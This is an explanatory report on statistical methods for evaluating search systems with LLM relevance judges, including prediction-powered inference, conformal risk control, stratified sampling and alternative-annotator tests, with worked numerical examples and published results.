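Suppose a system's average nDCG over 300 queries is 0.70 with model labels. On 30 of those queries, the average is 0.72 with model labels and 0.60 with human labels. The corrected score is 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58. This is lower than the human average of 0.60 because the model's scores suggest the 30 sampled queries were slightly easier than the rest.

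PPI works well if the judge's error is similar on every query, even if it is large. If the model's labels raised nDCG by exactly 0.12 on every query, a few human-labelled queries would be enough to remove the whole error. Suppose the scores from human labels and from model labels each have a standard deviation of 0.20 across queries, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.12. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error is 0.20/√30, or 0.037. Adding 300 model-labelled queries through PPI reduces it to approximately √(0.12²/30 + 0.20²/300), or 0.025, which would take about 65 human-labelled queries without PPI. But if the difference also has a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error with PPI is 0.038, slightly worse than with the human labels alone.

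A refinement guards against this by multiplying the model's scores by a number λ between 0 and 1, both in the overall average and in the correction. With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ at 1, it is the same as in the original method. The researcher chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. In the earlier example of 1,000 passages, with 200 random human labels, the best λ is about 0.44 and the interval is 28% to 39%, slightly narrower than the 27% to 40% from the human labels alone.

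To compare two systems, a researcher can apply PPI to the difference between their scores on each query. The human-labelled sample then measures how much the judge favours one system over the other, a bias that more model-labelled queries can't remove.

The main drawback is that assessors must label every document a query's score depends on. For precision at 4, they must label four documents per query. For nDCG, they must also label enough of the pool to find the ideal ordering. At 215 passages per query, as in the 2019 Deep Learning Track, 30 queries would take 6,450 human labels.

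### How much the model's labels add

*PRECISE* applies PPI to precision and tests it on Amazon's ESCI data, which pairs shopping queries with products. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error for precision at 4 was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50. A short follow-up, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), repeats this as its main result.

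The gain is modest. Reducing the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 is worth about 18 more human-labelled queries, or about 74 human labels. Sonnet's labels cost 946 dollars, while 74 human labels would cost less than 20 dollars at the 25 cents each that Faggioli and colleagues cite. Claude 3 Haiku cost 79 dollars and reached 3.86. *PRECISE* recommends labelling only 3,000 queries with the model, which cuts the cost by 95%. Puzzlingly, in its comparison of sample sizes, Sonnet's standard error rises from 3.45 with 300 model-labelled queries to 4.45 with 60,000, although more labels should lower it. The benefit evidently depends on settings such as λ.

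The method also helped Amazon choose among three versions of a shopping search in India. Using 100 queries labelled by humans and 8,400 labelled by the model, it ranked one version first. A live test confirmed the choice, and daily sales rose by about 4%. Divekar reports that the uncorrected model labels couldn't separate the three versions. This is a useful demonstration, but a random choice would have picked the best version a third of the time.

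### Conformal risk control

PPI gives one interval for a system's average and ignores how confident the judge was in each label. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested it alongside a method that uses the judge's confidence and can also give an interval for a single query. That method relies on conformal risk control, a general technique that widens a prediction until its error rate on labelled examples is no higher than a chosen limit.

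The method begins with the judge's probability for each grade. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 for grades 0 to 3, so the expected grade is 1.4. To get an optimistic value, the method removes some probability, say 0.3, starting from the lowest grade, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. This raises the expected grade to 1.86. Removing 0.3 starting from the highest grade instead gives a pessimistic value of 1.0. For a judge that puts 0.97 on grade 2 and 0.01 on each of the others, the same steps give a range of only 1.96 to 2.01.

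The method does this for every document, then computes the system's DCG separately from the optimistic and pessimistic values. It uses the human-labelled queries to set how much probability to remove at each end, so that the true score falls outside the interval at most 5% of the time. If the judge is too generous, both ends can lie below the judge's estimate. If the judge is overconfident, the method has to remove far more probability for the interval to reach the true scores. With too few labelled queries, the method reports that it can't give an interval.

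Oosterhuis and colleagues tested both methods on BM25's DCG@10, using Robust04 and the Deep Learning Tracks of 2019 to 2022. FLAN-UL2 graded the documents using prompts close to the assessors' instructions. Half of the queries were available for human labelling, and the other half supplied the true score. Over 500 repetitions, they counted how often each method's 95% interval contained that score. The baseline was bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty without the model, by repeatedly resampling the human-labelled queries.

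| Method | Human-labelled queries needed, Deep Learning | Human-labelled queries needed, Robust04 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | At least 40 | Just short of 95% with 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Fewer than 20 | Fewer than 40 |
| Conformal risk control | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 50 |

PPI needed the fewest labels partly because its intervals were wide. They were wider than the bootstrap's on the Deep Learning Tracks and about the same on Robust04. Conformal risk control gave the narrowest intervals on both collections. When the researchers deliberately corrupted FLAN-UL2's probabilities, PPI and conformal risk control still reached 95% coverage on average, but their intervals became wider than the bootstrap's once the labels were worse than uninformative. Bad model labels therefore made the intervals less precise but not misleading, at least with the 112 and 125 human-labelled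 queries in that test.

These results support both methods for measuring one system's score. They don't show that either can separate two good systems, because BM25 was the only system with an interval. The guarantee for conformal risk control is also weaker for averages than for single queries. To calibrate it for an average, Oosterhuis and colleagues drew 10,000 batches from the same small set of labelled queries. These batches overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 10,000 batches of new queries would. The judge, FLAN-UL2, is an old model, and a better one should produce narrower intervals. Conformal risk control also needs the judge's probability for each grade, or repeated answers from the judge to approximate those probabilities.

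### How to choose the human sample

All of these methods need a sample of human relevance judgments that represents the queries and documents in the evaluation. They fail in different ways when the sample is not representative.

PPI assumes that the average difference between human and model scores is the same in the sample as in the remaining passages. Suppose half of the sampled passages are relevant but only a third of the rest are, and q₁ and q₀ are again 0.9 and 0.7. In the sample, the judge accepts 60% and the assessor 50%, so PPI subtracts 10 points. The judge accepts 50% of the remaining passages, so PPI estimates that 40% are relevant, when 33% are. The formula with q₁ and q₀ still gives 33%, because the judge's error rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of that formula.

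In search, a judge's error rates often vary from one set of results to another. In Saha and colleagues' test on Wikipedia articles, for example, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly accepted a larger share of the non-relevant articles near the top of the ranking than far down it. A specificity measured on the whole pool would therefore be too high for the top ten. It is safest to sample at random from the evaluation's own queries and to include the results that count towards the score.

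Labels from LARA don't meet this requirement, because LARA sends people the documents whose labels are most doubtful. The judge's error rate would be much higher on those documents than on the rest. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume that the choice of items to label doesn't depend on earlier answers, though newer versions of PPI relax this assumption.

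### Measuring agreement with fewer human labels

Before using a judge, a researcher can check a random sample of its labels to estimate how well they match human ones. In *A Cost-Effective Framework to Evaluate LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) found that checking 16% of the labels was enough to estimate a judge's performance with 95% confidence.

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a judge labels 80% of passages non-relevant, with 5% of those labels wrong, and 20% relevant, with half of those wrong. The overall error rate is 14%. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 185 human labels on randomly chosen passages. If the researcher samples the two groups separately, in proportion to their size, 135 are enough, because chance no longer affects how many passages come from the error-prone group. Sampling that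 group more heavily would reduce the number to about 116. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends such uneven sampling, with fewer human reviews where the model predicts human judgments well. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* also uses stratification to narrow the intervals from PPI.

*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) tested proportional sampling on relevance labels. Three open models graded passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning Tracks and a 5% sample of Robust04. The procedure drew one label at a time, compared it with the human grade, and stopped when the 95% interval extended no more than 0.05 on either side. The table shows the average number of human labels this took with random sampling and with a separate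 group for each grade the model assigned.

| Collection and judge | Mean error: random | Mean error: by grade | Kappa: random | Kappa: by grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Mistral 7B | 1,016 | 794 | 368 | 362 |
| 2019, Llama 8B | 1,420 | 1,008 | 420 | 335 |
| 2019, Qwen 30B | 1,152 | 855 | 463 | 428 |
| 2020, Mistral 7B | 1,171 | 639 | 396 | 336 |
| 2020, Llama 8B | 1,534 | 748 | 429 | 363 |
| 2020, Qwen 30B | 1,175 | 642 | 518 | 438 |
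| Robust04, Mistral 7B | 451 | 337 | 1,298 | 1,782 |
| Robust04, Llama 8B | 1,045 | 246 | 956 | 1,282 |
| Robust04, Qwen 30B | 824 | 257 | 950 | 1,512 |

Mean error is the average distance between the model's grade and the human one. Stratifying reduced the number of labels needed to estimate it in every case. Grouping by token probability as well as grade saved up to 86% of labels, but the savings were less consistent. For every model and collection, the grade alone predicted whether a model's label was correct better than the token probability did, which is further evidence that these models' confidence is a poor guide to their mistakes.

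Stratifying slightly reduced the number of labels needed to estimate kappa on the Deep Learning Tracks but increased it on Robust04, where the models had put over 85% of the documents in one group. Qwen's stratified estimates on Robust04 were also too low, averaging 0.130 when the true kappa was 0.211, a larger error than the 0.05 margin should allow. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow is also risky, since a sample that happens to contain few errors will look precise too early. Averages over ten runs can't show how often the intervals contained the true value.

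A precise estimate of agreement doesn't make a judge acceptable. On the 2019 passages, the three models' grades were off by 0.79 to 1.00 on average, and knowing these averages to within 0.05 mostly confirms that the models are poor judges.

### Can a model stand in for an annotator?

No particular kappa value shows that a model is good enough, because human annotators also disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with individual annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items.

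The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that annotator or the model agrees more with the others. Suppose three annotators grade a passage 1, 1 and 2, and the model grades it 1. When the test leaves out the third annotator, the model matches both others and the third annotator matches neither, so the comparison favours the model. When it leaves out the first, the model and that annotator each match one of the other two, and the tie counts in favour of both.

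Because the model is cheaper than a human annotator, it is allowed to do worse by up to a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as an annotator 80 times, and the annotator does at least as well as the model 85 times. The annotator leads by 5 points. A t-test can rule out a lead of 20 points (p is about 0.006) but not one of 10 (p is about 0.2), so the model beats this annotator if ε is 0.2 but not if it is 0.1. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests.

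On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed the test with at least one prompt. None of these datasets involved search. Results also varied within a task. Every model that could read images passed the test on questions about the colour of skin lesions but struggled with questions about their shape.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) introduced a version that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the three falls. The model passes if disagreement very probably rises by no more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with a step-by-step reasoning prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each case. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. On a set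 of images with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Both tests are only as reliable as the annotators. A model can easily pass when the annotators are careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the annotators' agreement and qualifications. Omar and colleagues found that even random labels could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they advise against using their test when agreement is below 0.2. A model can also pass by matching the majority view while missing that of a smaller group.

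Both tests need at least three human labels per item, so standard TREC grades, which come from one assessor per query, can't be used for either. The court documents graded by four Brazilian auditors would be a better starting point.

Even a clear pass wouldn't show that the model can label a whole test collection. Both tests measure whether it can replace one person in a group, but an automatic evaluation replaces everyone with one model, which has the same tendencies on every query. The model could agree with people as well as another person does and still make most of its mistakes in favour of one kind of search system. Detecting this requires human labels on results from the systems being compared.
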